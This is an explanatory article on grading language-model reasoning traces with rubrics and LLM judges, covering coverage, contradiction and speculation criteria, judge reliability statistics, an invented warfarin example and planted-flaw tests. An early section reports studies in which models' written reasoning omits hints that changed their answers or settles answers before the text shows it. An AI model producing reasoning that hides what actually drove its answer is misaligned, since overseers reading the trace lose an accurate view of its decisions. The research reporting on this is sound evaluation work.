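# Rubrics for checking a model's reasoning against a reference analysis

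## Reasoning traces, reference analyses, rubrics and judges

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, often writes out its reasoning before it answers. This text is called a reasoning trace. One way to assess the trace is to compare it with a reference analysis of the same problem, which an expert or a stronger model has prepared in advance. A judge makes the comparison using a rubric, which is a set of criteria with rules for scoring and combining them. Each criterion is one checkable requirement on the trace. The judge can be a person, but it is usually another language model because people are slow and expensive.

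### What grading a trace can establish

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides step-by-step reasoning into the query (the question and any accompanying documents), the trace and the answer. Many grading methods also split the trace into steps, often at each blank line, which makes the size of a step depend on how the model learned to format its text.

Developers often measure reasoning by the share of final answers that are correct. This is weak evidence about the steps, because a model can guess, recall the answer from its training data or make two errors that cancel. On one set of olympiad-level mathematics problems that Lee and Hockenmaier cite, the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8%. This is why there is interest in grading the trace itself. But a trace can be good or bad in two different respects, and a judge can assess only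 one of them by reading it.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call a trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They call it faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on. Comparing a trace with a reference analysis helps assess its validity, but testing its faithfulness requires an experiment in which researchers change a step that should matter, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

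A model's reasoning trace can differ from the computation that produced its answer because nothing forces the model to do its reasoning in the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this in terms of paths from prompt to answer. When the trace is faithful, the prompt shapes the trace, which then shapes the answer. An unfaithful trace may look plausible, but the prompt shapes the answer through a path that bypasses it.

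In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and added hints to the prompts, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the share of traces that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates spread over 12.9 percentage points. Still, even the best of these models left out the hint about one time in ten, and a trace that does so could contain everything in the reference analysis and get full marks.

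*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that in nine open-weight models, internal signals often indicated a settled answer well before the text reached one. The measure captures only when a model commits to an answer, not everything it represents internally, and the models were fairly small, at 7 to 32 billion parameters.

A careful reader might hope to spot the steps that did the work. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this directly. They took a trace up to a given step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they repeated the exercise with the step included. The difference is the step's advantage:

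A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here, s is the text so far, a is the step, V is the rate before the step and Q is the rate after it. In one geometry problem, two self-checks read almost alike. The earlier one did not change the rate, but the later one, in which the model found a sign error in one point's position, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

Language-model judges who saw only the text were poor at telling such steps apart. The best untrained judge scored one-ninth of the maximum that the noise in the data allowed. Judges that Du and colleagues trained for the task reached roughly half that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on traces with right ones. These results come from mathematics problems and small models, so the numbers may not carry over to other settings. A step can also be logically necessary and have zero advantage, because the model would have got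 there anyway. This matters for rubrics because a reference analysis can identify only which steps belong in a sound analysis, not which steps influenced the model.

Nwadike and colleagues think this is no reason to give up on traces. They treat faithfulness as something to measure and improve, and they note that the written reasoning itself matters when a student learns from it, an engineer debugs with it or a software agent acts on one of its intermediate results. Where a program can check the arithmetic, verify the proof or replay the agent's actions, they prefer that check to a judge's opinion, and they regard rubric-based judging as a fallback whose results should count for less. In much of medicine, law and ethics no such program exists, so rubric-based judging has to be used.

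### Reference analyses and what they add

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, survey the sources of grading standards. They regard human expertise as the best source and its cost as the main obstacle. For HealthBench, a test of medical dialogue, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Standards can also come from published cases. One project they describe turned the structure of court judgments into checkpoints for legal reasoning, which gives the criteria some legal authority without new expert labour. Alternatively, stronger models can write the reference, or researchers can collect several successful traces on one problem and keep the steps the traces share, assuming that a lucky route is unlikely to recur.

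A reference turns much of the judge's job into comparison, whereas a judge without one must know or work out the answer before it can recognise a mistake. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, measured the difference on whole answers rather than traces. They had 11 open models choose the better of two answers and counted how often the choice matched that of human annotators. The average was 73.7% without a reference and 79.1% with a reference from GPT-4o, a stronger model, and explicit instructions on how to use it. The instructions mattered, since two earlier prompts that supplied the same kind of reference with little guidance reached only 74.0% and 74.8%. The judges also agreed with each other more often, in 81.4% of comparisons against 76.6%.

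In *From Text to Voice* (2026), two judges rated the same tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software, with and without the correct answer. Both judges gave higher scores without it, and the shift was too systematic to be chance. The obvious explanation is that judges miss more errors when they have no answer to compare against. Some of the difference could also come from judges marking down acceptable calls because they differed from the official answer.

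That second possibility arises with any reference, because a problem can have more than one valid solution. Lee and Hockenmaier use the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, 12 − 6 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. Another is 6 − 4 = 2, 5 + 7 = 12, 2 × 12 = 24. A judge who compares the second solution with the first line by line will mark down a valid step. So a rubric should require only the key steps in the reference analysis, which are the points that any adequate trace must contain, in whatever wording or order.

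Judges also don't always follow the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with ones that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to grade by the new reference. This helps somewhat when the reference is wrong, but it defeats the purpose of having a reference when the reference is right and the judge is misinformed. The experiment covered short factual answers, so how often this happens with long analyses is an open question.

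### Rubrics and the score

Rubrics began in education as scoring guides for teachers. Chen and colleagues require a rubric's criteria to be explicit, organised, separable from each other, and open to independent checking. Some rubrics, such as HealthBench's, apply to the final response, and others apply to the steps before it.

A general rubric applies to every problem. The criterion "the trace does not contradict the case material", for example, works equally well for a tax question and a heart attack. A problem-specific rubric names the particular facts of one problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes general principles as a prior distribution over criteria, held before the grader sees any problem, and a problem-specific rubric as that distribution updated once the problem is known. General rubrics are easy to reuse but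 can miss what matters most in a particular case. In the grading of computer code, according to Chen and colleagues, question-specific rubrics far outperformed generic ones. However, somebody has to write a new rubric for each problem, and the reference analysis is the natural source for it.

Take a man on warfarin, a blood thinner, who asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The reference analysis might contain three key steps: the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding (weight 5), paracetamol is usually the safer choice (weight 2), and he should check with a pharmacist or doctor first (weight 1). The judge gives each criterion a verdict c, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, or something in between if the rubric allows partial credit. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, gives the usual way to combine k verdicts:

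S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose a trace recommends paracetamol and a call to the pharmacist but never mentions bleeding. Its score is (0 + 2 + 1) / 8, or 0.375. Its coverage, the unweighted share of key steps it contains, is two out of three, or 0.67. The two figures differ only because of the weights, which are somebody's opinion about what matters, so a reader of such scores should want to see them. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between rubrics of different lengths. For the sum to make sense, a yes must always count in the trace's favour, so a criterion about a fault has to ask whether the fault is absent. Some developers skip the arithmetic and have the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score. That costs less, but nobody can see which criterion lowered the score.

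The judge checks four things when comparing a trace with the reference analysis. The first is whether the trace lacks a key step, as this one lacks the bleeding risk. The second is whether it contains speculation, which is a claim presented as established without support from the case material, the reference or accepted knowledge, such as a kidney disease the man never mentioned. The third is whether it contains a contradiction, which is a claim that cannot be true together with the reference, the case material or another claim in the trace that has not been withdrawn. An example is the claim that ibuprofen has no effect on bleeding. The fourth is whether the trace addresses harm, that is, who could be hurt, how, how badly, and what follows for the answer.

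Questions about omission, support and consistency closely resemble criteria in the older literature on reasoning traces. Lee and Hockenmaier sort existing criteria into groundedness (is the step true to the query?), validity (is it free of error?), coherence (do earlier steps supply what it needs?) and utility (does it help towards the right answer?). None of these covers harm. Their survey deals mainly with mathematics, logic and factual questions, where a bad step doesn't directly hurt anyone.

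The use of rubrics has grown quickly. Chen and colleagues date the shift from overall impressions to explicit criteria to the years up to 2023, when rubrics were used mainly for evaluation. They date the large-scale use of rubric scores in training to 2025 and 2026. In training, the score serves as a reward, and the developer adjusts the model to increase it. Shan and Shao list 19 training methods of this kind, for text, software agents, images and audio. *The Rules of the Game* lists medical question answering, research reports and agents' use of tools among the areas of evaluation. Most of this work concerns finished responses, and its results apply to traces only by analogy.

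### How to tell whether a judge is any good

Even with the same rubric, the score depends on the judge applying it. To check a judge, researchers need cases where they know the right verdicts, either because experts graded them or because the researchers planted the flaws. Suppose a set of traces has 200 steps, and an expert considers 20 flawed and 180 sound. A judge flags 24 steps, including 15 of the 20 flawed ones.

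| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | share of flawed steps that the judge flags | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Precision | share of the judge's flags that fall on flawed steps | 15 of 24, or 62.5% |
| False positive rate | share of sound steps that the judge wrongly flags | 9 of 180, or 5% |
| Agreement | share of all steps on which judge and expert give the same verdict | 186 of 200, or 93% |

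More than a third of this judge's flags are wrong, even though its false positive rate is only 5%, because sound steps outnumber flawed ones nine to one. Raw agreement can also mislead. A judge that flags nothing would agree with the expert on 180 of the 200 steps, or 90%. Statisticians therefore use Cohen's kappa to correct for chance. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by flagging at random at their usual rates, and divides the result by one minus that chance agreement. The judge in the table scores (0.93 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.64, and the judge that flags nothing scores zero.

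*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in software agents, reports that its judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers, but how much this shows depends on how many of those answers were correct. For more than two graders, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. *Tiny Moves* (2026) applies it to two human raters and a model together. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is considered good. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) reports 0.867 among four language models, but these came from two companies and could make the same mistakes. Four people therefore also rated one model's judgments, and the correlation was 0.82. This was a sensible precaution, since *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

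## How to write criteria for missing steps, contradiction and speculation

A judge can apply a criterion consistently only if its wording makes clear what counts as meeting it. Some published rubrics don't do this. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses a single factuality score from 1 to 5, and the judge deducts points for invented facts, unsupported assumptions and claims that contradict the problem. A trace with "some factual errors or unsupported claims" gets a 3. A developer can't tell from the 3 whether the model misread the question or made something up, and those faults may need different remedies. Separate criteria avoid this problem, provided each fault is defined in a way the judge can apply.

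### The four categories behind the criteria

Lee and Hockenmaier's four categories are factuality, validity, coherence and utility. Factuality means that a reliable source supports the factual content of a step. One part of it is groundedness, or agreement with the query. If a document in the query gives Einstein's birth year as 1879, a step that gives it as 1789 is ungrounded. In mathematics, groundedness means using the numbers and constraints in the question. The other part is parametric knowledge, meaning facts that the model has to supply because the query doesn't contain them. A program that searches reference works can check trivia of this sort, but Lee and Hockenmaier regard checking subtle common-sense knowledge as an open problem.

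In factual questions, researchers usually count a step as valid if the earlier steps entail it or, less strictly, don't contradict it. In mathematics, they more often require that the calculation is correct. Strict entailment would fail much sound medical reasoning, where the evidence makes a diagnosis likely without proving it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) therefore requires only that each inference is clinically defensible on the evidence available at that point.

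A step such as "Next, we add 42 to 16" lacks coherence if nothing before it explains where the 42 came from. Shuffling the steps of a sound trace also makes it incoherent, even though each step may still follow from the question. Judgments of coherence are partly subjective. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another group annotating the same dataset did not.

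A step has utility in the narrow sense if it belongs to a known correct solution. In the broader sense, its utility is an estimate of the model's chance of succeeding from that point, which researchers usually get by having the model finish the problem many times.

A step can fail in several of these ways at once, so a rubric built on the categories can penalise one mistake more than once. The categories are also newer than many of the tools they describe. In 2022, Golovneva and colleagues released ROSCOE, an early list of errors in reasoning traces with automatic metrics for them. Lee and Hockenmaier classify its logical-inference metrics under factuality, validity and coherence.

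The criteria for missing steps, contradiction and speculation map onto the four categories only roughly:

| Criterion | Closest category | Where the fit is poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing step | Coherence, if a later step depends on it; otherwise utility in the narrow sense | An absent step has no text to score |
| Conflict with the case material | Factuality (groundedness) | Fits well |
| Conflict with the reference | Factuality or validity, depending on the claim | The reference may be wrong |
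| Conflict within the trace | Validity | The trace may have withdrawn one of the claims |
| Speculation | Factuality; also validity, if the trace presents the claim as a conclusion | A labelled hypothesis is not a fault |

The four categories fit missing steps worst because they all describe steps that the trace contains. A missing step may show up as incoherence if a later step relies on it, but often none does. In the trace that recommended paracetamol to the man on warfarin without mentioning bleeding, every step could be factual, valid, coherent and useful. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo cite MedR-Bench, a clinical benchmark, for the same pattern of accurate reasoning that omits critical steps. Finding such an omission requires a list of the steps that should be there.

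### Choosing the key steps

Two benchmarks show how to make the list. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *MME-CoT* to test models that reason about images. They gave GPT-4o each question with its correct answer and had it draft an explanation, because drafts written without the answer were less accurate. Human annotators then used the drafts to write down the conclusions a solver must reach and the details a solver must see in the image, each in its simplest form. Where a draft was no use, the annotators worked out a solution themselves. The result was 3,865 key steps for 837 reasoning questions, about 4.6 per question.

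*THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025) did something similar for 1,375 problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with reference solutions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its list is much finer, with an average of 9.7 key steps per problem. It defines a key step as one that no solver can omit on the way to the correct answer.

Their own results suggest that many of the steps don't meet this definition. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also one of the models they tested, answered 94.25% of the problems correctly, but its traces contained only 81.29% of the key steps. Even if it had missed every key step in every problem it got wrong, that would account for less than 6 of the nearly 19 missing percentage points, leaving about 13 from problems it solved. The model may have done some steps without writing them down, or the judge may have failed to recognise them. The remaining explanation is that the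 list contains steps a correct solution can skip.

Two of the published examples make that explanation plausible. One problem asks how much work it takes to charge a 10-microfarad capacitor to 100 volts, and its key steps include converting the capacitance to farads. A solver who stays in microfarads gets ½ × 10 × 100² = 50,000 microjoules, or 0.05 joules, without that conversion. Another problem asks for the mass of one cholesterol molecule. Its first key step restates the molecular mass given in the question, so a model that doesn't repeat it loses coverage.

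Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo offer a better test of whether a step is essential. They call a model's request for information essential if leaving it out would materially compromise the assessment or decision, and the same test works for key steps. If a competent expert would accept an analysis without the step, it should have a low weight or come off the list. Each step should also contain just one conclusion. "The combination is risky, so use paracetamol" contains two, and a judge who finds only one of them in a trace can't correctly mark the step as either present or missing.

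Hindsight is another danger, because whoever writes a reference analysis often knows how the case ended. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo tell assessors to use only the evidence available to the model at the point of decision. When a patient's chest pain later turned out to come from a blood clot in the lung, the reference can require the trace to include a clot among the possible causes if the early findings pointed that way, but it can't require a firm diagnosis before the scan. Jiang and colleagues also want the case authors to fix the requirements before anyone reads the models' responses. If someone changes the scoring rules afterwards, every affected response needs scoring again, and any test of agreement between raters should use responses that nobody has scored before.

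### Computing coverage

Coverage is simple to compute when a problem has one accepted solution. When it has several, *MME-CoT* keeps a separate list for each and uses the one that the trace matches best:

coverage = max over k of (matched steps of solution k ÷ all steps of solution k)

Both benchmarks call this figure recall. The two solutions to the Game of 24 problem show why the maximum matters. They share only one of their three steps, 5 + 7 = 12, so a trace that follows one solution would get 33% if the judge used the list for the other. Taking the maximum over both lists gives it 100%. Li and colleagues also annotated alternative solutions, but their published formula uses a single set of reference steps. Pooling the five distinct steps of these two solutions into one set would give the trace 60%, because it follows only one of them.

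No list of solutions is complete, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so a judge needs an instruction for traces that reach the same decision by an unlisted route. A sensible instruction is to give credit for a step that serves the same purpose as a listed one, and to refer the trace to a person if it is unclear whether the step does. Li and colleagues' judge already accepts the same idea in different words, as long as the numbers and equations agree.

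Coverage alone favours long traces, since a model that writes down everything it can think of will probably include most of the key steps. Both benchmarks therefore also compute precision, here the share of the trace's steps that are sound. Their definitions of precision differ, which affects scores a lot. In *MME-CoT*, the judge divides the trace into image descriptions, inferences and background information, and excludes the background information. A remaining step counts as correct if it appears in the reference, is logically correct, or describes the image faithfully. The overall score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

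The formula printed in *THINK-Bench* counts only the steps that match a reference step. The judge's instructions include the label "Reasonable" for valid steps outside the reference, but the formula leaves them out. Read literally, it penalises a trace for every true and relevant point that the reference writer omitted. The instructions also cap the judge's output at 35 steps. One tested model, Qwq-plus, averaged more than 5,700 tokens (short pieces of text) per response, so the judge may have had to merge or drop steps, which could easily remove a contradiction.

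### Matching steps of different sizes

To check coverage, a judge looks in the trace for each key step of the reference. To find contradiction and speculation, the judge instead takes each step of the trace and looks for what supports it. This is hard because models and reference writers split their reasoning into steps differently.

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026) gives a language model the question, the reference solution, the trace, general instructions and a few worked examples. The model goes through the trace once. For each step, it lists the sentences of the question, the steps of the reference and the other steps of the trace that are relevant to it. It then explains whether the step is correct, names the type of any error, and labels the step +1 or −1.

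One step in a trace can match two steps in the reference. In a problem from *THINK-Bench*, three pencils and an eraser cost $1.24, and five pencils and the same eraser cost $1.82. The reference might first find that two pencils cost 58 cents and then divide by two, while a trace does both in one sentence: "The two extra pencils cost 58 cents, so each costs 29." A method that pairs each trace step with a single reference step would find support for only half of that sentence, but SPARE can pair it with both reference steps. When the reference instead does in one step what the trace does in two, SPARE can judge a trace step by the reference together with a neighbouring trace step. About 20% of the steps that Rizvi and colleagues labelled by hand needed to be paired with more than one step.

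They compared SPARE's labels with their own on 30 school-level problems and 56 competition problems. SPARE labelled 87.5% of steps correctly on the school problems and 76.2% on the competition problems. Tree search, an alternative that doesn't use the reference steps, has a model finish the problem several times from each point and counts how often it gets the right answer. Its accuracy was nearly the same, at 87.3% and 76.4%, but it used an average of 10,569 tokens per problem, compared with 4,591 for SPARE.

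Among steps with a single partner, SPARE caught 70% of the wrong ones, and 83% of its flags were right. Tree search caught 85%, but only 75% of its flags were right. A judge that aligns steps with a reference may therefore be fairly trustworthy when it flags a step but still miss nearly a third of the errors. The samples were small, and all the problems were in mathematics.

Rizvi and colleagues also used the labels to train models that grade steps without seeing a reference. When these graders helped choose among 20 attempted solutions, accuracy was 0.1 to 2 percentage points higher than with graders trained only on final answers, across four datasets. They were much worse at locating errors. On the competition-mathematics part of ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, two of these graders found it in 6.1% and 16.0% of flawed solutions. A grader trained on human labels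 found it in 48.0%, but that grader was built on a model specialised for mathematics and had about six times as much training data. The two SPARE graders recognised about 90% of the fully correct solutions, but this is easier for a grader that flags few errors.

All these results depend on correct reference solutions. Rizvi and colleagues expect that an error in the reference would affect only the steps aligned with it, but they haven't tested this.

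### Contradiction

Conflicts with the case material, with the reference and within the trace deserve separate criteria because a judge needs different evidence for each.

Conflict with the case material is usually the easiest contradiction to establish. If the man writes that he takes warfarin and the model writes in its trace that he takes no regular medicines, the judge can quote both passages, and anyone can see the conflict without medical training.

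Conflict with the reference takes more care, because a trace can differ from the reference without contradicting it. The judge should ask whether both claims could be true. For example, if the reference recommends paracetamol and the trace recommends resting the knee, the patient can do both. Even when the claims are incompatible, the reference may be wrong. If the case material and accepted knowledge favour the trace, an expert should check the reference before anyone marks the trace down.

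A judge can find a contradiction within the trace without a reference. If a trace gives the maximum dose as three tablets a day and later as six, the judge can tell there is a mistake without knowing which figure is right. But models often switch from one idea to another partway through a trace, which makes contradictions harder to score. Li and colleagues counted these switches by looking for phrases such as "alternatively" and "wait a moment", and found an average of 0.28 per response for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.63 for Qwq-plus. If every abandoned idea counted as a contradiction, Qwq-plus would fail almost every time, often for checking its work.

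Only claims that still stand at the end of the trace should count as contradictions. A claim is withdrawn when the trace rejects or corrects it and neither the later steps nor the answer rely on it. Writing "let me double-check that" and then moving on does not withdraw a claim. Li and colleagues treat this as an invalid reflection, along with reflections that repeat earlier content or reach a wrong conclusion. The same rule has to apply to coverage, so a key step that appears in the trace but is later rejected isn't covered.

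Under the precision instructions in *THINK-Bench*, the judge labels every step and makes no exception for mistakes the model later corrects, so those mistakes still lower its precision. This is useful for measuring how often a model makes mistakes on the way to an answer, but it is a poor measure of whether the finished analysis contradicts itself.

### Speculation

A criterion for speculation must not discourage a model from considering possibilities, which it ought to do in a reasoning trace. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo treat a claim as unsupported if it is not a documented finding, a defensible inference or general medical knowledge.

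For the man with the sore knee, "he takes warfarin" is documented. "He probably has regular blood tests" is a defensible inference, because people on warfarin usually do. "Warfarin slows clotting" is general knowledge. "His knee pain comes from arthritis" is unsupported, since his message gives no cause. A judge is likely to miss the arthritis claim because it sounds reasonable. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo explicitly count a patient-specific finding that is plausible but undocumented as an unsupported claim.

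"His knee pain may come from arthritis" would be fine. But if the trace later includes a decision to treat arthritis without further evidence, the possibility is being treated as a fact, and the judge should count it as speculation from that point on. A general disclaimer doesn't make an unsupported claim acceptable. In the King's College London rubric, a response that includes "please consult a doctor" without addressing the particular uncertainty gets 2 out of 5 for how it expresses uncertainty, and one that identifies the source of the uncertainty gets at least a 3.

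A good trace will usually include true points beyond the key steps, so a claim isn't speculation just because the reference doesn't contain it. To decide whether such a claim is supported, the judge has to draw on the case material and its own knowledge, and sometimes neither will be enough. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo provide the verdict "Indeterminate" for ratings that an assessor can't make, distinguish it from "not applicable" and from poor performance, and ask why and how often it was used. Without this option, a judge that doesn't know a true but obscure fact has to guess, and might well call it speculation.

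### Graded anchors from King's College London

The rubric by Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, who first released it in September 2026, has seven domains with scores from 1 to 5. Most scores have an anchor, a short description of the performance that earns them, but a few of the scales describe only scores 1, 3 and 5. The anchors for groundedness, validity and completeness correspond fairly closely to speculation, contradiction and missing steps. In shortened form, they are:

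| Score | Groundedness | Validity | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A factual error that could directly harm the patient | Errors or contradictions that undo the conclusion or could lead to harmful treatment | Several critical components missing |
| 2 | Significant errors without immediate danger, or plausible inventions | Several unsupported inferences, contradictions or leaps; important conclusions don't follow | One critical component missing, which weakens or changes the conclusion |
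| 3 | Minor inaccuracies that wouldn't mislead | One or two questionable inferences that leave the main conclusion intact | All critical components present, some supporting steps missing |
| 4 | Accurate throughout; consistent with the case and with medical consensus | Evidence supports every clinically important inference | All critical and most supporting components present |
| 5 | Evidence supports the claims about the patient; fact, inference and general knowledge kept apart where confusing them would matter | As for 4, with the link to the evidence made explicit | All required components, or defensible equivalents, connected to the conclusion |

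The completeness anchors are the most useful of the three because they separate critical components from supporting ones and accept equivalent routes. A weakness of the groundedness anchors is that one claim can fit two scores. A 4 requires claims to be consistent with the case, and the arthritis claim is, since nothing in the man's message rules it out. The same claim also fits the wording for a 2, as a plausible invention. A rater who remembers the definition will choose the 2, but one who reads only the table could reasonably choose either.

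The scale also combines the kind of error with its severity. A wrong dose gets a 1 for groundedness, while an invented symptom and a significant error about an established fact both get a 2. The score helps readers judge how serious an error is, but the rater's notes are more informative about what went wrong.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether two raters would give the same scores with the rubric, whether the scores reflect the quality of clinical reasoning, or whether they are useful in practice. They recommend a pilot on 10 to 20 cases with expert annotation. There is some reason to expect raters to disagree, since they report that even trained examiners using a related instrument for human trainees reached only fair-to-good agreement on reasoning.

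### The warfarin question, step by step

A fuller reference analysis for the man on warfarin has five key steps, with new weights. It is invented, and a doctor or pharmacist would have to check it before anyone used it to grade a model.

| Key step | Weight | In the trace? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | 2 | Yes |
| 2. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining, where bleeding may start | 1 | No |
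| 3. He should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees | 2 | Yes |
| 4. Paracetamol is usually the safer painkiller | 1 | No |
| 5. Signs of bleeding, such as black stools, need urgent medical attention | 1 | Yes |

Coverage is 3/5, or 60%. Weighted coverage is (2 + 2 + 1)/7 = 5/7, or about 71%. It is higher because the trace omits only steps with a weight of 1.

The trace makes eight claims:

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
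| --- | --- | --- |
| A. He takes warfarin | Supported | Documented in his message |
| B. Warfarin slows clotting | Supported | General knowledge, absent from the reference |
| C. Ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding | Supported | Key step 1 |
| D. His knee pain comes from arthritis | Speculation | His message gives no cause |
| E. He should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees | Supported | Key step 3 |
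| F. A gel puts less of the drug into the blood than a tablet does | Supported | General knowledge, absent from the reference |
| G. A couple of ibuprofen tablets would not affect his risk of bleeding | Contradiction | Cannot be true together with key step 1 |
| H. He should get help at once if his stools turn black | Supported | Key step 5 |

Six of the eight claims, or 75%, have support. Taken literally, the formula in *THINK-Bench* would give a precision of 3/8, or 37.5%, because only C, E and H match the reference. Under the method of *MME-CoT*, a judge would probably exclude A, B and F as background and find three of the remaining five claims correct, or 60%. All three figures describe the same trace, so a precision figure means little without its definition.

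The wording of the criteria matters just as much, because a judge could defend either verdict under most of the vague versions in this table. All of the precise versions follow the convention that a yes counts in the trace's favour.

| Fault | Vague wording | Precise wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing step | The trace covers the main risks. | The trace states that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding. Any wording counts, but saying only that the drugs "interact" does not. |
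| Conflict with the case material | The trace fits the question. | No claim that the trace still holds at its end conflicts with what the man says about his medicines, symptoms or history. |
| Conflict with the reference | The trace agrees with the reference. | No claim that the trace still holds at its end is incompatible with a key step. Different advice that he could follow as well is not a conflict. |
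| Conflict within the trace | The trace is coherent. | No two claims that the trace still holds at its end are incompatible. Ignore claims that it has rejected or corrected. |
| Speculation | The trace does not speculate. | Every claim about the man that the trace presents as fact is in his message or follows from it. Accept general medical knowledge and possibilities labelled as such. |

Even precise criteria can penalise one mistake twice. Claim G conflicts with both the reference and claim C, which is never withdrawn in the trace. Suppose the three conflict criteria have a weight of 2 each, speculation has a weight of 1, and the key steps bring the total to 14. The trace earns 5 for its key steps and 2 for not conflicting with the case material, for a score of 7/14, or 50%. If the judge counts claim G only once, the trace also earns the 2 for internal consistency, because no other claims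 clash, raising its score to 9/14, or 64%.

One way to prevent this is to put the checks in a fixed order and stop at the first one that gives a verdict:

1. If the trace has withdrawn the claim, set it aside.
2. If the claim conflicts with the case material, the reference or another claim that the trace still holds, record a contradiction. Where several of these apply, use the first.
3. If the claim is documented, generally accepted, a defensible inference or a labelled possibility, record it as supported.
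4. If none of these applies and the judge has enough information to decide, record speculation.

The second check comes before the fourth because a contradicted claim usually lacks support too. A judge who checked for support first would classify claim G as speculation and might miss its conflict with the reference.

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo instead handle overlaps by having the rater record each underlying error once, give it an identifier and assign it to one main dimension. The error can lower another score only if it has a separate consequence there, and the rater links the two entries so that nobody reports them as independent errors. Claim G could harm the man, so it gets a 1 for groundedness. It might also justify a 1 for validity, since it leaves him with contradictory advice about a dangerous combination. Someone who read only the two scores would think the trace had two serious problems,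 but the notes would show that both came from one sentence.

This approach also covers a mistake that causes both a missing step and a contradiction, which the ordered checks can't resolve because they apply only to claims. Suppose the model had explicitly rejected claim C in favour of claim G. Key step 1 would no longer be covered, so coverage would fall to 2/5, or 3/7 with the weights, and claim G would still contradict the reference. The lower coverage is accurate and worth reporting. But the model has made only one mistake about bleeding, so the rater should link the missing step to the contradiction and deduct only once in any combined score.

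## Tests with planted flaws: what judges catch and miss

Precise criteria don't help if the judge overlooks the faults they describe. Researchers can measure how often that happens by planting a flaw at a known place in a trace that people have already checked, then seeing whether the judge notices it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies the same design to human readers, using 42 traces with planted flaws because the errors that models make on their own are hard to control.

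A judge could get a perfect score on damaged traces by flagging everything, so the test needs undamaged ones too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which plants errors in scientific papers, uses one clean copy of each paper and three damaged ones. It spreads twelve errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, over the three damaged copies so that none has an unrealistic number.

The final answer can also distort the result. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites evidence that judges tend to confirm the answer instead of checking the steps, so it damages the steps and the answer separately. One version deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the correct answer back at the end, so a judge that rejects the trace must have looked at the reasoning.

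### One illogical step

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested three language models as judges: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and DeepSeek-V3.1. They started from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had labelled every step. They kept 450 solutions in which every step was correct and moved the solution forward. The median solution had 13 steps.

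A language model then rewrote one step in each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. In one rewrite, "add 19x" became "subtract 19x". In another, "5! = 120" became "4! = 24", which is true but a different calculation. The rewritten step was always between 30% and 90% of the way through, so a judge couldn't find it by reading only the beginning and the end.

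In the first test, the judge read the solution up to the rewritten step and decided whether that step followed. Mittal and Arike then repeated the test with the original step to measure false positives.

| Judge | Illogical steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 points |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 points |

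DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most illogical steps, but it also flagged nearly three in ten sound ones. o4-mini caught almost as many with about a third of the false alarms, so it is the better judge for most purposes.

All three judges caught the same 79.8% of the rewritten steps. They often missed different ones, and Mittal and Arike suggest that combining judges could raise detection above 98%. But if a flag from any one judge is enough, the false positive rate is at least 29.6%, the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. Requiring all three to agree would keep it to at most 10.4% but would miss about a fifth of the illogical steps.

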